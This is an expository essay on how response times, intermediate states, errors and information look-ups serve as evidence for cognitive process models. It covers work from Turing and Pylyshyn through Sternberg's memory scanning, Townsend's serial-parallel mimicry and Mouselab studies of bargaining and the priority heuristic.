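# Response times and intermediate steps as evidence of simulated cognitive processes

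## How response times and intermediate steps can reveal a process

Psychologists who study thinking mostly see its results, such as the answer to a sum or the move played on a chessboard. Since the 1860s they have also measured what happens between the question and the answer. The most common measurement is response time, the time from the presentation of a problem to the answer. Researchers also record eye movements, which facts a person looks up, and what the person says or writes along the way. Cognitive scientists call all of these process data, and use them to choose between models that predict the same answers by different steps. More recently, researchers have begun training neural networks to predict process data directly, but it is unclear what a network must have inside it to succeed.

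A famous early example of a response time appears in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), where the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game in which an interrogator, typing questions over a teleprinter, tries to tell a machine from a human. In Turing's imagined sample conversation, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764. The respondent, presumably the machine, pauses for about 30 seconds and answers 105621. The correct sum is 105721. Fokker points out in *The Chess Example in Turing's Mind Paper is Really about Ambiguity* that this is just the slip a person adding by hand would make. The tens column comes to 12, and the respondent forgot to carry the 1 into the hundreds.

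The delay and the slip look human, but they don't show that the machine did the arithmetic as a human would. Later in the paper, Turing answers the objection that a machine would be exposed by its accuracy by saying that one programmed for the game "would deliberately introduce mistakes". On that reading, the machine finds the right sum almost at once, alters a digit and waits. Fokker reports Douglas Hofstadter's suggestion that the machine may instead add column by column and have actually dropped a carry. The interrogator would see the same transcript either way. Turing called the possibility that machines think very differently from us a very strong objection, but held that it need not trouble us if a machine could play the game well. That reply doesn't help a psychologist who wants to know how people add.

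### Weak and strong equivalence

An outcome-level model predicts only which answer or choice a person gives. A process-level model also specifies the steps that lead there, and so makes predictions about response times, errors and intermediate states. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn drew a corresponding distinction in *What is Cognitive Science?*, a set of class notes from 1998. He called a theory weakly equivalent to a person if it accounts only for the person's input-output behaviour, and strongly equivalent if it also gives the algorithm that produces that behaviour.

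One can multiply 27 by 14 by repeated addition or by school long multiplication. Repeated addition starts at 27 and adds 27 thirteen times, passing through 54, 81, 108 and so on to reach 378. Long multiplication finds 27 × 4 = 108 and 27 × 10 = 270, then adds them to get 378. The methods agree on every pair of whole numbers, so they are weakly equivalent. In *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, the philosopher David Buller calls two procedures strongly equivalent if they are weakly equivalent, each intermediate state of one has exactly one counterpart in the other, and the counterparts occur in the same order. These methods fail that test because the thirteen additions cannot be paired this way with two products and a sum. Dawson (2022), in *Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition*, sets a stricter test, requiring the two systems to share their basic built-in operations as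 well as their algorithm.

The neuroscientist David Marr drew a similar distinction in his 1982 book *Vision*. His computational level describes what a system computes and why, the algorithmic level describes the representations and steps it uses, and the implementation level describes the physical system that carries them out. The two multiplication methods are the same at the computational level but differ at the algorithmic level. An outcome-level model may fall short of even the computational level, because it can fit a person's choices without explaining what purpose they serve.

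Philosophers disagree about whether we need to choose between weakly equivalent models. Buller discusses an example from Owen Flanagan, in which a computer turns each number *n* into (*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)(*n* − 4)(*n* − 5) + *n*. It outputs 1 to 5 for the inputs 1 to 5, and then 126 for 6. The programmer reveals that the machine actually ends each run by adding 2*n* and subtracting *n*, instead of adding *n*. Flanagan would accept both descriptions as explanations. Buller objects that they are rival hypotheses about one machine, and that at most one can be true, because the machine either passes through the extra states or it doesn't. Buller seems right if the question is how the machine works, but either description is enough to predict its next output.

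### What counts as evidence

If rival theories predict the same answers, we need other evidence to choose between them. Pylyshyn's main proposal was to use relative complexity, judged by which problems take longer. For example, repeated addition takes thirteen additions for 27 × 14 but forty for 27 × 41. Long multiplication takes four single-digit products for either problem, with perhaps one more carry for the second. A person who takes about three times as long on the second problem is probably not using long multiplication.

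The way response time grows with the input matters much more here than the total time. A quick adder and a slow one may use the same method, and part of any response time is spent moving a finger to a button. *Constraining Functional Architecture*, a chapter of Pylyshyn's book *Computation and Cognition* (1984), therefore compares how the number of steps varies with properties of the input. Combining several steps into one larger step doesn't change this pattern, provided that each step takes the same time whatever the input. This rules out combining the steps of a loop whose number of repetitions depends on the input, as it does in repeated addition. Pylyshyn rightly regarded a matching pattern as necessary but not sufficient for strong equivalence, because quite different searches through memory can produce identical response times.

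The method has a gap, because a theory of multiplication specifies steps but not how long they take, and experimenters can time a person but can't count the person's steps. Buller argues that one can compare a ranking of problems by number of steps with a ranking by response time only if each kind of step corresponds to a regular kind of brain process. Otherwise, a problem with ten slow steps might take longer than one with fourteen quick ones, and the times would be no evidence for or against the theory. Experimenters usually assume that more steps take more time. This is a reasonable assumption about the brain, but response times can't establish it.

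Intermediate states offer a more direct check. Someone interrupted halfway through 27 × 14 might report having reached 189. That is seven 27s, so it fits repeated addition, and the school method never produces it. Experimenters look for such states by having people think aloud or by tracking their eyes as they work. Pylyshyn warns that people may give a tidy account afterwards and that they also miss states, so a gap in the record does not show that nothing happened.

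Errors can also reveal a process. Someone who multiplies 27 by 14 through repeated addition and miscounts by one will be off by 27, and will answer 351 or 405. Someone who uses long multiplication and forgets to shift the second row will add 108 to 27 and get 135. Researchers have used such evidence extensively to study children's subtraction. Pylyshyn describes the BUGGY model of John Seely Brown and Richard Burton, which relies entirely on observed errors, without timings or thinking aloud. A child who answers 45 to 52 − 17, for example, may be subtracting the smaller digit from the larger in every column, and the same rule predicts what the child will get wrong next. Buller also objects that if rival theories already reproduce people's wrong answers along with their right ones, errors can no longer distinguish between the theories. Whether something counts as evidence of a process therefore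 depends partly on what the models were built to match.

Pylyshyn's remaining test is whether beliefs and goals alter the process. A fixed property of the mind's machinery should not change when someone rewords the question. Stephen Kosslyn had people memorise a map, picture it, fix their attention on one place and press a button when they could "see" another. The farther apart the two places were on the map, the longer people took, and Kosslyn concluded that mental images are laid out in something like space. But the instructions had told people to scan. Liam Bannon, in work that Dawson recounts, repeated the experiment and got the same result, then asked people only for the compass bearing of the second place from the first. The effect of distance vanished. It also vanished when Pylyshyn had people imagine a light going off at one place and coming on at another. His explanation is that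 people know how long it takes to scan a real map and reproduce that time in imagination, because they suppose the experimenter wants it. If so, the original timings were genuine but reflected people's understanding of the task.

### A machine that outputs a time

A programmer could build a machine that prints two numbers for every multiplication, the product and a time in seconds, both of which perfectly match what people do. Pylyshyn denied that such a machine would be an adequate model of the process, "no matter how well these outputs fit the observed data". *Rules and Representations* (Pylyshyn, 1988) compares two theories that predict the same times. One calculates the time from an equation, while in the other the time corresponds to the number of operations the system performs to reach the answer. Pylyshyn thought psychologists would obviously prefer the second.

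He did not explain why in that passage, but the 1984 chapter suggests a reason: a theory explains little if it has as many adjustable parts as data points. When the steps that produce the answer also determine the response time, nobody can adjust one without affecting the other, and a mistaken account of the steps can get either the answer or the time wrong. With the equation, however, one can refit it to new timings without changing the rest of the machine. Response time is therefore good evidence of a process when it is a by-product of a model built for something else, but a close match is to be expected when the model was fitted to the times themselves.

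Pylyshyn's machine was a thought experiment, but researchers have since built chess networks that look much like it, with an output for thinking time. These networks are trained to predict. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. To train one, researchers repeatedly feed it recorded cases, such as chess positions with the move a person chose in each, measure how far its output is from the record, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. The network's method for choosing a move comes from these adjustments rather than from a programmer.

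A position enters such a network as a list of numbers. Each layer turns the list it receives into a new one, whose entries are called activations, and the last layer produces the output. One run from input to output is called a forward pass. Because the number of layers is fixed, the network does essentially the same amount of arithmetic for an obvious recapture as for a position that a grandmaster would think about for twenty minutes, so its running time can't be used to measure relative complexity. The network must instead output human thinking time as a number, using a prediction head, a small output layer that computes one quantity from the network's internal state. One head may predict the move and another the thinking time in seconds.

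Pylyshyn's argument shows that the pair of outputs is not enough to establish that such a network contains a real process, but the network may still contain one. Its layers might carry out a series of steps that resembles a person's, with the time head using information from those steps. Or the time head might rely on simple cues such as the move number and the time left on the clock. Researchers have an advantage over psychologists here because they can record every activation in the network and change any of them.

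They do so with two tools that are easy to confuse, probes and interventions. A probe is a simple classifier trained to recover some piece of information from a network's activations. Suppose a probe could tell from a middle layer of a network that does addition whether the tens column carries. This would show that the network holds that information, but not that its answer depends on it, since a network can hold information that has no effect on its output. Researchers can test whether the answer depends on it with an intervention, which changes an input or an internal activation and holds the rest fixed. For example, a researcher could give the network Turing's sum and alter the activations that mark the carry out of the tens column so that they indicate no carry. If the answer changed from 105721 to 105621, the same error as in Turing's example, that would be good evidence that the network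 was using the carry.

A network trained to predict people's thinking times as well as their choices may or may not have to reproduce their thinking, depending on what makes that thinking slow. For example, someone who multiplies by repeated addition takes longer the larger the multiplier, so a network could predict the time for 27 × 41 from the 41 alone, without multiplying. If someone adds in columns and slows down at every carry, the network must count the carries. Whether one column carries can depend on the column to its right, so the network must work through much of the sum. It still needs only the carries, and could predict the time correctly without working out the digits of the answer.

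## Memory scanning: different processes with identical response times

When people make almost no mistakes, we can learn little from their answers about how they reached them, and most of the evidence has to come from response times. In *High-Speed Scanning in Human Memory* (1966), the psychologist Saul Sternberg studied such a task. Eight students each saw a random series of one to six digits, one digit at a time. Two seconds later, they saw a warning signal and then a test digit. They had to pull one lever as quickly as possible if the test digit had been in the series and another if it had not. After seeing 5, 2 and 9, for example, a student should pull the "yes" lever for 2 and the "no" lever for 7. The students pulled the wrong lever on only 1.3% of trials.

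The average response time rose in an almost perfectly straight line with the number of digits in memory. Each extra digit added about 38 milliseconds to an extrapolated zero-digit time of 397 milliseconds, which gives about 435 milliseconds for one digit and 625 for six. In a second experiment, six other students kept the same set of one, two or four digits in mind for many trials. The slope was again 38 milliseconds, so practice with a particular set evidently did not speed up the search. Many laboratories have since repeated the task, and *A common short-term memory retrieval rate may describe many cognitive procedures* puts the average slope for visually presented items at 37 milliseconds.

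Sternberg concluded that people compare the test digit with the remembered digits one at a time. On this account, the slope is the average time for one comparison, and the 397 milliseconds cover everything that doesn't depend on the length of the list, such as seeing the test digit and pulling the lever. The search would then run at about 26 digits per second, roughly four times as fast as people can say digits silently to themselves. The students reported silently rehearsing the digits, but this is too slow to be the search, so Sternberg treated it as a separate process that keeps the list in memory.

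Sternberg also concluded that the search is exhaustive, meaning that it continues to the end of the list even after finding a match. A person who stopped at the match would need six comparisons to answer "no" to a list of six, but only three and a half on average to answer "yes". In general the averages would be *n* and (*n* + 1)/2, so the line for "yes" answers would be half as steep as the line for "no" answers. In the second experiment the two slopes were practically equal. In the first, the "yes" line was steeper by 9.6 milliseconds per digit, which is the opposite of what stopping early would produce. This difference arose mainly because "yes" answers were unusually fast when the list had only one digit, and it was not significant for lists of two to six digits. Sternberg pointed out that an exhaustive search could be faster if checking for a match is slow, because the person would check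 once at the end instead of after every digit.

### A parallel search with the same times

The straight line rules out some searches that compare all the digits at once. If all the comparisons started and ended together, the length of the list would not affect response times. If they started together but took different amounts of time, the person would have to wait for the slowest one, which would usually take longer when the list was longer. Response times would then rise with each added digit, but by less each time. Sternberg calculated the largest increase that independent comparisons of this kind could produce, and the observed times rose by more than that.

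That calculation assumed that a comparison runs just as fast when others are running at the same time. The psychologist James Townsend showed in 1971 that a parallel search can match a serial one if the comparisons share a limited capacity. The simplest example uses exponentially distributed times. An exponential process is equally likely to finish in the next millisecond however long it has already been running. If it finishes at an average rate *v*, the probability that it is still running after time *t* is e^(−*vt*), and its average duration is 1/*v*. To fit Sternberg's slope, 1/*v* must be 38 milliseconds.

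A serial search gives the whole rate *v* to one digit, then to the next, until the list is finished. The gap between one completion and the next therefore always has the same exponential distribution. A parallel search can instead divide *v* equally among all the digits it has not yet finished. With *k* digits left, each comparison runs at rate *v*/*k*, and the probability that none of them finishes within time *t* is

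(e^(−*vt*/*k*))^*k* = e^(−*vt*).

The *k* cancels, so the wait for the next completion has exactly the distribution it has in the serial search.

With one digit, the two searches are the same and take 38 milliseconds on average. With two digits, each parallel comparison starts at half speed and would take 76 milliseconds on average at that speed. With two running at once, the first finishes after 38 milliseconds on average. The other then runs at full speed and takes another 38 on average, because the time an exponential process has already run doesn't reduce the expected time remaining. The average total is therefore 76 milliseconds.

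With three digits, all three comparisons run at a third of the full rate until one finishes. The remaining two then run at half the full rate, and the last runs at the full rate. The three gaps average 38 milliseconds each, for a total of 114. With four digits, the comparisons start at a quarter of the full rate, and the four gaps total 152. The table lists these averages alongside those for a parallel search in which every comparison runs at the full rate throughout. All figures are in milliseconds and exclude the time taken to see the digit and respond.

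| Digits in memory | Serial search | Parallel search, each comparison at full speed | Parallel search with shared capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | 38 | 38 |
| 2 | 76 | 57 | 76 |
| 3 | 114 | 70 | 114 |
| 4 | 152 | 79 | 152 |

The two searches that match also have the same spread of times. For two digits, both have a 41% chance of lasting longer than 76 milliseconds. If the serial search goes through the digits in random order, even a record of when each comparison finished would look the same. This is model mimicry, in which models with different processes predict identical data. The two searches are still not strongly equivalent, because the serial search makes one comparison at a time and the parallel search may make four at once. In *Serial vs. Parallel Processing* (1990), Townsend stressed that the mathematics doesn't make a parallel machine serial, and shows only that this particular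 experiment can't distinguish the two.

Many psychologists continued to read a straight line as a sign of serial search, often because they thought this was the simpler explanation. Townsend replied that which explanation seems simpler often depends on the theorist. In some search tasks, for example, practice makes the line almost flat. A parallel search that gains capacity with practice explains this more simply than a serial search that turns into a parallel one. According to Emory University's *Scanning Short-Term Memory*, a laboratory exercise for students, Sternberg reviewed fifty years of evidence in 2016 and concluded that serial exhaustive search was still the best explanation. That may be right, but the straight line in his 1966 results can't establish it.

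### Crossing two factors

Researchers can learn more by changing how long each part of the process takes than by changing only the number of items. Sternberg proposed a way to do this in 1969, the additive-factor method. Suppose a person first reads the test digit and then searches the list. Blurring the digit should slow the reading, and lengthening the list should slow the search. If the stages come one after the other and each change affects only its own stage, blurring should add the same amount of time, say 60 milliseconds, at every list length. If it adds more for longer lists, either blurring also slows the comparisons or the process doesn't consist of two such stages.

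The original method had nothing to say about what a parallel process would do in such an experiment. Townsend and others later worked this out. In the simplest design, a person memorises two items, and the experimenter makes each of them either easy or hard to compare with the test item. The test item matches neither, so the person must finish both comparisons before answering "no". Suppose that comparison times are exponential and average 40 milliseconds for an easy item and 80 for a hard one. The average search times in milliseconds are then:

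| Items | Serial search | Parallel search, independent comparisons | Parallel search with shared capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both easy | 80 | 60 | 80 |
| One easy, one hard | 120 | 93 | 120 |
| Both hard | 160 | 120 | 160 |

In the serial search, making an item hard always adds 40 milliseconds. In the parallel search with independent comparisons, it adds 33 milliseconds if the other item is easy and 27 if the other is hard, because some of the extra time overlaps with the other comparison. The interaction contrast measures how much the added time depends on the other item's difficulty. It is the time for two hard items, minus the times for the two mixed conditions, plus the time for two easy items. It is 0 for the serial search and about −7 for the independent parallel search.

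Averages discard much of the information in the data, and Townsend and Georgie Nozawa extended the comparison to whole distributions in 1995. Their approach is known as systems factorial technology. For every time *t*, one takes the proportion of trials still unanswered in each of the four conditions and combines the four proportions in the same way as the averages. Let *D*₁(*t*) be how much more likely the first comparison is to have finished by time *t* when its item is easy than when it is hard, and *D*₂(*t*) the same for the second. For independent parallel comparisons that must both finish, the contrast works out as

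−*D*₁(*t*) × *D*₂(*t*).

If easy items are finished sooner, neither *D* can be negative, so the contrast is never above zero. In the serial search, the contrast starts out negative and later becomes positive, and the negative and positive areas cancel. With the times used above, it is about −0.04 after 40 milliseconds of searching and +0.02 after 240. These signs don't depend on the times being exponential, so the test is much more general than one that fits a particular formula.

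This reasoning depends on selective influence, the assumption that each factor changes the duration of only one component. The parallel search with shared capacity violates this assumption. When the first item is hard, its comparison uses half the capacity for longer, so the second comparison also takes longer to finish. The whole capacity stays in use until both are done, so the total time is the sum of the times each would need alone, just as in the serial search. The first and last columns of the table are therefore identical, as are the full distributions. Crossing the factors can rule out independent parallel comparisons, including those that slow down as their number increases, but it can't rule out this version of Townsend's counterexample.

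Selective influence is also hard to check, because nobody can time the components separately. If it holds, making an item harder should never increase the proportion of trials answered by any given time, and researchers can test this. Data can pass the test even if the assumption is false, but failing it is evidence against the assumption. Lentz, He and Townsend (2014), in *A new perspective on binaural integration using response time methodology*, timed listeners as they detected a tone in noise with one ear or both. Their data failed the tests of selective influence, and they accepted that they could not use the method to decide whether the two ears work in series or in parallel.

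The experiments also require a lot of data. Fific (2014), in *Double jeopardy in inferring cognitive processes*, calculates that a full design for *n* processes needs 2^*n* conditions, which is 4 for two items but 64 for six. Each condition also needs many trials, because response times vary widely. In Fific's example, one person did the same one-item memory task four times and took 455, 245, 300 and 801 milliseconds. A contrast of 7 milliseconds is easy to miss against that much variation. Because the evidence for a serial process is the absence of an interaction, a small experiment may appear to support a serial process only because it failed to detect an interaction.

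Averaging over people would reduce the noise, but it assumes that everyone uses the same process. Fific imagines a study of multiplication in which half the participants use long multiplication and half draw lines and count the crossings. Their average time would correspond to neither method. Similarly, a group with equal numbers of serial searchers and independent parallel searchers would show an average contrast of about −3.5 milliseconds, though no individual member would show that contrast.

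Some of Townsend's other tests use displays in which every item is a target, so the person can answer "yes" as soon as one comparison is finished. A serial search then takes the same time however many targets there are, while many parallel searches get faster with more targets, because the first comparison tends to finish sooner when more are running at once. Townsend judged that such experiments mostly favour parallel processing. A speed-up is good evidence against a standard serial search, but a constant time is weaker evidence for one. The shared-capacity search would also give a constant time, because its first comparison finishes in 38 milliseconds on average for any number of targets.

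Another approach is to interrupt the search. At that point, a serial search should have at most one partly processed item, while a parallel search may have several. If the items have parts, such as the strokes of a letter, people interrupted during a parallel search should confuse several items with similar-looking ones on the same trial. Townsend noted that some mixed processes, such as a search that keeps switching between unfinished items, could still be mistaken for parallel ones.

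### How far behaviour can identify a process

Psychologists studying mental images met a similar problem. In 1971 Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed people pairs of drawings of three-dimensional objects and asked whether the two objects were the same or mirror images. The time to answer "same" increased linearly with the angle between the objects, by about a second for every 60 degrees. Shepard and Metzler concluded that people rotate a picture-like mental image at a limited speed. But a system that stored the object as a list of edges and their directions could produce the same response times by updating the directions one degree at a time until the descriptions matched, with each update taking about 17 milliseconds.

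The psychologist John Anderson generalized this point in *Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* (1978). Experimenters observe only the behaviour that a representation and the process using it produce together. If two kinds of representation hold the same information, a theorist can translate one into the other, apply the original process and translate the result back. The new system will give the same answers as the old one, and it will take the same time if the theorist is free to choose how long the translations and the other steps take. Anderson concluded that it may be impossible to tell from behaviour alone whether people think in images or in descriptions.

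Pylyshyn (1979), in *The rate of "mental rotation" of images*, agreed that one can in principle adjust the process to make up for any change in the representation, but denied that the resulting theories would be equally good. A process invented to fit one result must also explain others; otherwise there is no reason to believe in it. Physicists could likewise change their account of mass and compensate by changing their account of force, but they would lose generality. Pylyshyn therefore thought psychology was no worse off than other sciences. This is a fair reply to the claim that the choice between theories is arbitrary, but any single experiment remains ambiguous, and the reply only works if the theories disagree about other results.

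Pylyshyn looked for such a result in the speed of mental rotation. If people first rotate a whole image and then compare it with something, a harder comparison should add the same amount of time at every angle. This reasoning follows the additive-factor method, with angle and comparison as the two factors. In the first experiment, 13 people mentally rotated a simple line figure, such as a divided triangle, and judged whether a second shape, tilted by 0, 35, 70 or 105 degrees, was part of it. A second experiment compared parts that stood out in the figure with parts that did not.

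Response time rose less steeply with angle when the part was a natural unit of the figure, and the slope also changed with practice and with the figure. Pylyshyn concluded that people work through the figure piece by piece. The result is strong evidence against a process that rotates the whole image before comparing it. It is weaker evidence against images in general, because people may rotate one piece of an image at a time, and Pylyshyn allowed that such a process could have picture-like components.

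In *Unfalsifiability and Mutual Translatability of Major Modeling Schemes for Choice Reaction Time* (2014), Matt Jones and Ehtibar Dzhafarov extended the problem to evidence accumulation models of how people make quick choices. In these models, a decision process adds up evidence until it reaches a threshold. In one of them, the linear ballistic accumulator, each possible response has its own total, which rises in a straight line, and the first total to reach the threshold decides the response. The rates at which the totals rise vary from trial to trial, and Jones and Dzhafarov asked what happens if there are no limits on how they vary.

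Suppose that someone chooses "left" after 500 milliseconds on 30% of trials and "right" after 800 milliseconds on the rest. With a threshold of 1, the model fits these data perfectly if the total for "left" rises at 2 units per second on 30% of trials, the total for "right" rises at 1.25 units per second on the rest, and the other total stays at zero each time. The same method works for any other pattern of choices and times. Jones and Dzhafarov proved a similar result for the drift-diffusion model, in which the evidence also fluctuates within each trial, by making those fluctuations negligible.

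In practice, researchers assume that the rates follow a normal distribution, which rules out this recipe. Jones and Dzhafarov argued that much of what the models predict therefore comes from an assumption that researchers had treated as a technical convenience. Andrew Heathcote, Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and Scott Brown replied that nobody had proposed a model with unlimited freedom, and that the models people actually use make predictions that can fail. Philip Smith, Roger Ratcliff and Gail McKoon objected that a diffusion model without appreciable fluctuations within a trial is no longer a diffusion model. Jones and Dzhafarov answered that it is still useful to know which assumption produces which prediction. The models in use are testable, but a good fit to choices and response times supports the accumulation process only together with the assumed distribution of rates.

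## Bargaining and gambles: what people look up before they choose

Someone choosing between two gambles needs to know the prizes and the probabilities. The psychologists John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson studied how people look up this information using Mouselab, a computer program that hides each piece of it in a box on the screen. The person opens the boxes with the mouse, and the program records which ones they open, in what order and for how long. *Automatic discovery and description of human planning strategies* describes Mouselab as one of the first computerized methods for tracing a decision process.

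Such records are better evidence that a person didn't use a number than that they did. A person who never opens a box can't have used the number inside it, unless they could remember it or work it out from something else, but a person who opens the box may still ignore the number.

### Bargaining over a shrinking sum

*Detecting Failures of Backward Induction* (Johnson, Camerer and colleagues, 2002) used this method to study bargaining. Two players have $5.00 to divide, and the first player proposes a split. If the second player refuses, the sum shrinks to $2.50 and the second player proposes. If the first player refuses, the sum shrinks to $1.25 and the first player makes a final offer. If the second player refuses it, both get nothing. The three sums are hidden in boxes.

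Economists solve this game by backward induction, starting from the last round. In that round, the second player should accept almost anything, so the first player can expect to keep about $1.25. In the second round, the second player must therefore offer $1.25 and can keep the other $1.25. The first player should foresee this and offer $1.25 at the start, keeping $3.75. *Cognition and framing in sequential bargaining for gains and losses* (1993), an earlier report on the same game, gives this equilibrium.

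The equilibrium offer is the second sum minus the third. If the third sum were $2.00 instead of $1.25, the equilibrium offer would fall to $0.50. The first sum, $5.00, doesn't affect the offer as long as it is the largest, so a player who opens only the first box sees neither of the amounts needed to calculate it.

The average offer was $2.11, much closer to an equal split than to $1.25. Players may have worked out the equilibrium but rejected it as unfair or expected the other player to reject it. Or they may never have worked it out. The look-ups favour the second explanation, because players did not open the boxes in the order or for the length of time that backward induction requires. Johnson and colleagues call this pattern limited lookahead.

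They also had people bargain with "robots", computer players that people knew would play the equilibrium strategy. Nobody needs to be fair to a robot or fear that it will refuse out of spite, but the average offer fell only to $1.84. After instruction in backward induction, the same players' offers to robots averaged $1.22. Ordinary offers had exceeded the equilibrium by 86 cents. Playing against robots removed 27 cents of that excess, and instruction removed the other 59, bringing offers slightly below the equilibrium. This rough division agrees with the conclusion that limited computation explains most of the departure and fairness some of it.

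Instruction also changed players' look-ups, which then fitted backward induction. This supports the inference that untrained players weren't reasoning backwards, because it shows that the boxes don't prevent such reasoning and that the look-up record can reveal it. It doesn't show that untrained people would ever reason this way, since people taught a method may look things up in the order they were taught. When trained players bargained with untrained ones, offers settled about halfway between $1.25 and $2.11. *High-Stakes Failures of Backward Induction* (Klein Teeselink, van Dolder and colleagues, 2022) documents similar failures outside the laboratory and for larger sums, using more than 40 years of a game on the American television show *The Price Is Right*.

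### The priority heuristic

Look-ups have been harder to interpret in research on gambles. Expected utility theory multiplies the value of each prize by its probability and adds up the results for each gamble. People should then choose the gamble with the higher total. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory adjusts the values and probabilities but still multiplies and adds. Researchers usually treat both as outcome-level models of choice. *The Priority Heuristic* (Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, 2006) proposed a process-level model without multiplication.

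For gambles with two possible gains, a person following the heuristic makes up to three comparisons:

1. Compare the smallest gains. If they differ by at least a tenth of the largest gain on offer (rounded to a number such as 200 or 500), take the gamble with the higher smallest gain.
2. Otherwise, compare the probabilities of the smallest gains. If they differ by at least 10 percentage points, take the gamble where the smallest gain is less likely.
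3. Otherwise, take the gamble with the higher largest gain.

In a choice between an 80% chance of 4,000 and a certain 3,000, a tenth of the largest gain is 400, which rounds to 500. The smallest gains, 0 and 3,000, differ by more than that, so the person stops there and takes the certain 3,000, as 80% of people did. Dividing both chances of winning by four gives a choice between a 20% chance of 4,000 and a 25% chance of 3,000. Both smallest gains are now 0, and the chances of getting nothing, 80% and 75%, are too close to settle the choice, so the person takes the chance of 4,000, as 65% of people did. Expected utility theory can't explain both majorities, because dividing both chances by four doesn't change which gamble has the higher expected utility.

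Across 260 problems from four earlier studies, the heuristic matched the majority's choice 87% of the time. The best of three rival theories that multiply and add matched it 79% of the time, using parameters estimated from other problems. Counting majorities can overstate a model's accuracy, since matching a 51% majority counts as much as matching a 95% one. The heuristic also fails when one gamble is much better. Given a choice between a 74% chance of 88 and an 86% chance of 19, a person using it would choose the second, but most people chose the first. Brandstätter and colleagues therefore restrict it to difficult choices, in which the gambles have similar average payoffs.

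They also tested the heuristic with response times. If people stop as soon as a comparison decides the choice, problems that need three comparisons should take longer than problems that need one. With 121 students, the median times for two-outcome gambles were 10.1 seconds for three comparisons and 9.3 for one. For five-outcome gambles, they were 11.8 and 10.3. The differences were in the predicted direction, but they weren't statistically significant for losses or for gambles with dissimilar average payoffs. This is weak evidence for the heuristic, because gambles that need only one comparison also differ conspicuously, and an evidence accumulation model that gives conspicuous differences more weight could predict the same times.

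### Testing the heuristic with look-ups

The heuristic comes with the assumption that people read everything once before they begin to choose. Under that assumption everyone opens every box, so opening the probability boxes doesn't in itself count against the heuristic, even though someone who decides on the smallest gains alone has no use for the probabilities. The test depends on the order in which people open the boxes and on which ones they open again.

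Johnson, Schulte-Mecklenbeck and Willemsen (2008), in *Process Models Deserve Process Data*, ran such a test with Mouselab. People often moved between a prize and its own probability, as they would if they were multiplying the two. Someone using the heuristic should instead compare the same attribute across gambles, such as the smallest gain in each. Of the 28 tests, 11 matched the heuristic's predictions, 3 significantly contradicted them and 14 were inconclusive. The paper concluded that the heuristic captures some of the variation in attention to prizes but misses major features of the data.

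In a reply, Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, in *Postscript*, agreed that moves between prizes and probabilities were the most important of the three failures, but argued that their critics had misjudged what to expect. They counted the moves each theory predicts for two gambles with eight boxes in all, including the initial reading:

| Type of move | Heuristic, one comparison | Heuristic, two comparisons | Heuristic, three comparisons | Multiplying and adding |
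|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between a prize and its probability | 4 | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| Elsewhere within a gamble | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Same attribute, between gambles | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 |

Seven of the moves in every column come from the reading phase. As a result, moves between a prize and its probability make up 42% to 50% of the total under the heuristic and 57% under the rival theories. The reading phase is plausible, but it makes the heuristic much harder to tell apart from its rivals.

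The reply also disputed a measure based on the ratio of moves between a prize and its probability to moves between gambles. The critics had taken a ratio above 1 as evidence against the heuristic. Brandstätter and colleagues calculated that a person who works through one gamble at a time would have a ratio of 4, and a person who compares attributes would have a ratio of 0.5. A group with equal numbers of each would average 2.25, so 1 is a poor dividing line for averages of individual ratios. Adding up everyone's moves before dividing, however, gives the same group a ratio of 6 to 5, or 1.2, so the right dividing line depends on how the researchers combined the data.

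*Testing process predictions of models of risky choice* (Pachur, Hertwig and colleagues, 2013) reports two further Mouselab experiments by a team that included all three researchers who proposed the heuristic. In the first, 40 students chose between 24 pairs of gambles with similar average payoffs. The order in which they opened boxes was closer to the heuristic's predictions than to those of multiplying and adding, though it matched neither well. The heuristic also predicts more openings when more comparisons are needed, but the average number fell slightly, from 13.2 for one comparison to 11.9 for three.

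The second experiment used problems where the heuristic and prospect theory predict opposite choices. The heuristic correctly predicted 62% of individual choices when the average payoffs were close, but only 25% when one was five or six times the other. People also made more moves within gambles on these easy problems. Pachur and colleagues suggest that people multiply and add, or do something similar, when a choice is easy, and compare attributes when it is hard.

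How often someone looks at a number is poor evidence of how much weight they give it, though look-ups are commonly read that way. In the same experiment, people opened the largest prizes nearly twice as often as the smallest, yet models that give priority to the largest prize predicted choices no better than chance. The smallest prize was zero in every problem, so people had little reason to check it again. Look-ups in the first experiment also depended on how much the two numbers differed, perhaps because two similar numbers are easier to remember.

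Eye tracking doesn't need boxes because all the numbers stay on the screen while a camera records where people look. Fiedler and Glöckner (2012), in *The Dynamics of Decision Making in Risky Choice*, found that people mostly looked within gambles and that the direction of their search didn't change during a decision. This is a problem for the heuristic even with its reading phase, because people should switch to comparing attributes between gambles after they finish reading. People also looked more at prizes that were larger or more likely, whereas the heuristic's search order is fixed.

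Stewart, Hermens and Matthews (2015), in *Eye Movements in Risky Choice*, recorded 48 people choosing between simple gambles such as a 50% chance of £200 and a 40% chance of £500. Eye movements followed much the same pattern across choices and throughout each one, except that people made more of them when the gambles were similar and looked increasingly at the gamble they went on to choose. Stewart and colleagues found this inconsistent with both the priority heuristic and prospect theory, if prospect theory is read as a description of the process of choosing. Earlier eye-tracking studies they review found that fixations lasted only about 200 milliseconds, which seems too short for deliberate multiplication. Every gamble in their own study paid nothing if lost, so they couldn't test the heuristic's first comparison. Even so, the heuristic seems to predict difficult choices better than it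 describes how people make them.

### Planning by clicking

In 2022 the psychologist Frederick Callaway and colleagues used look-ups to study planning. Participants moved a cartoon spider through a web, choosing a route of three moves. Each of 16 locations had a hidden reward of −10, −5, +5 or +10 points, all equally likely. Before moving, participants could click on a location to reveal its reward, but only if it was next to the start or to one they had already revealed. They had to wait three seconds after each click. There were only eight possible routes but more than 2.7 billion possible sequences of clicks, so the researchers could use the clicks to distinguish between many models that they could not tell apart from the routes alone.

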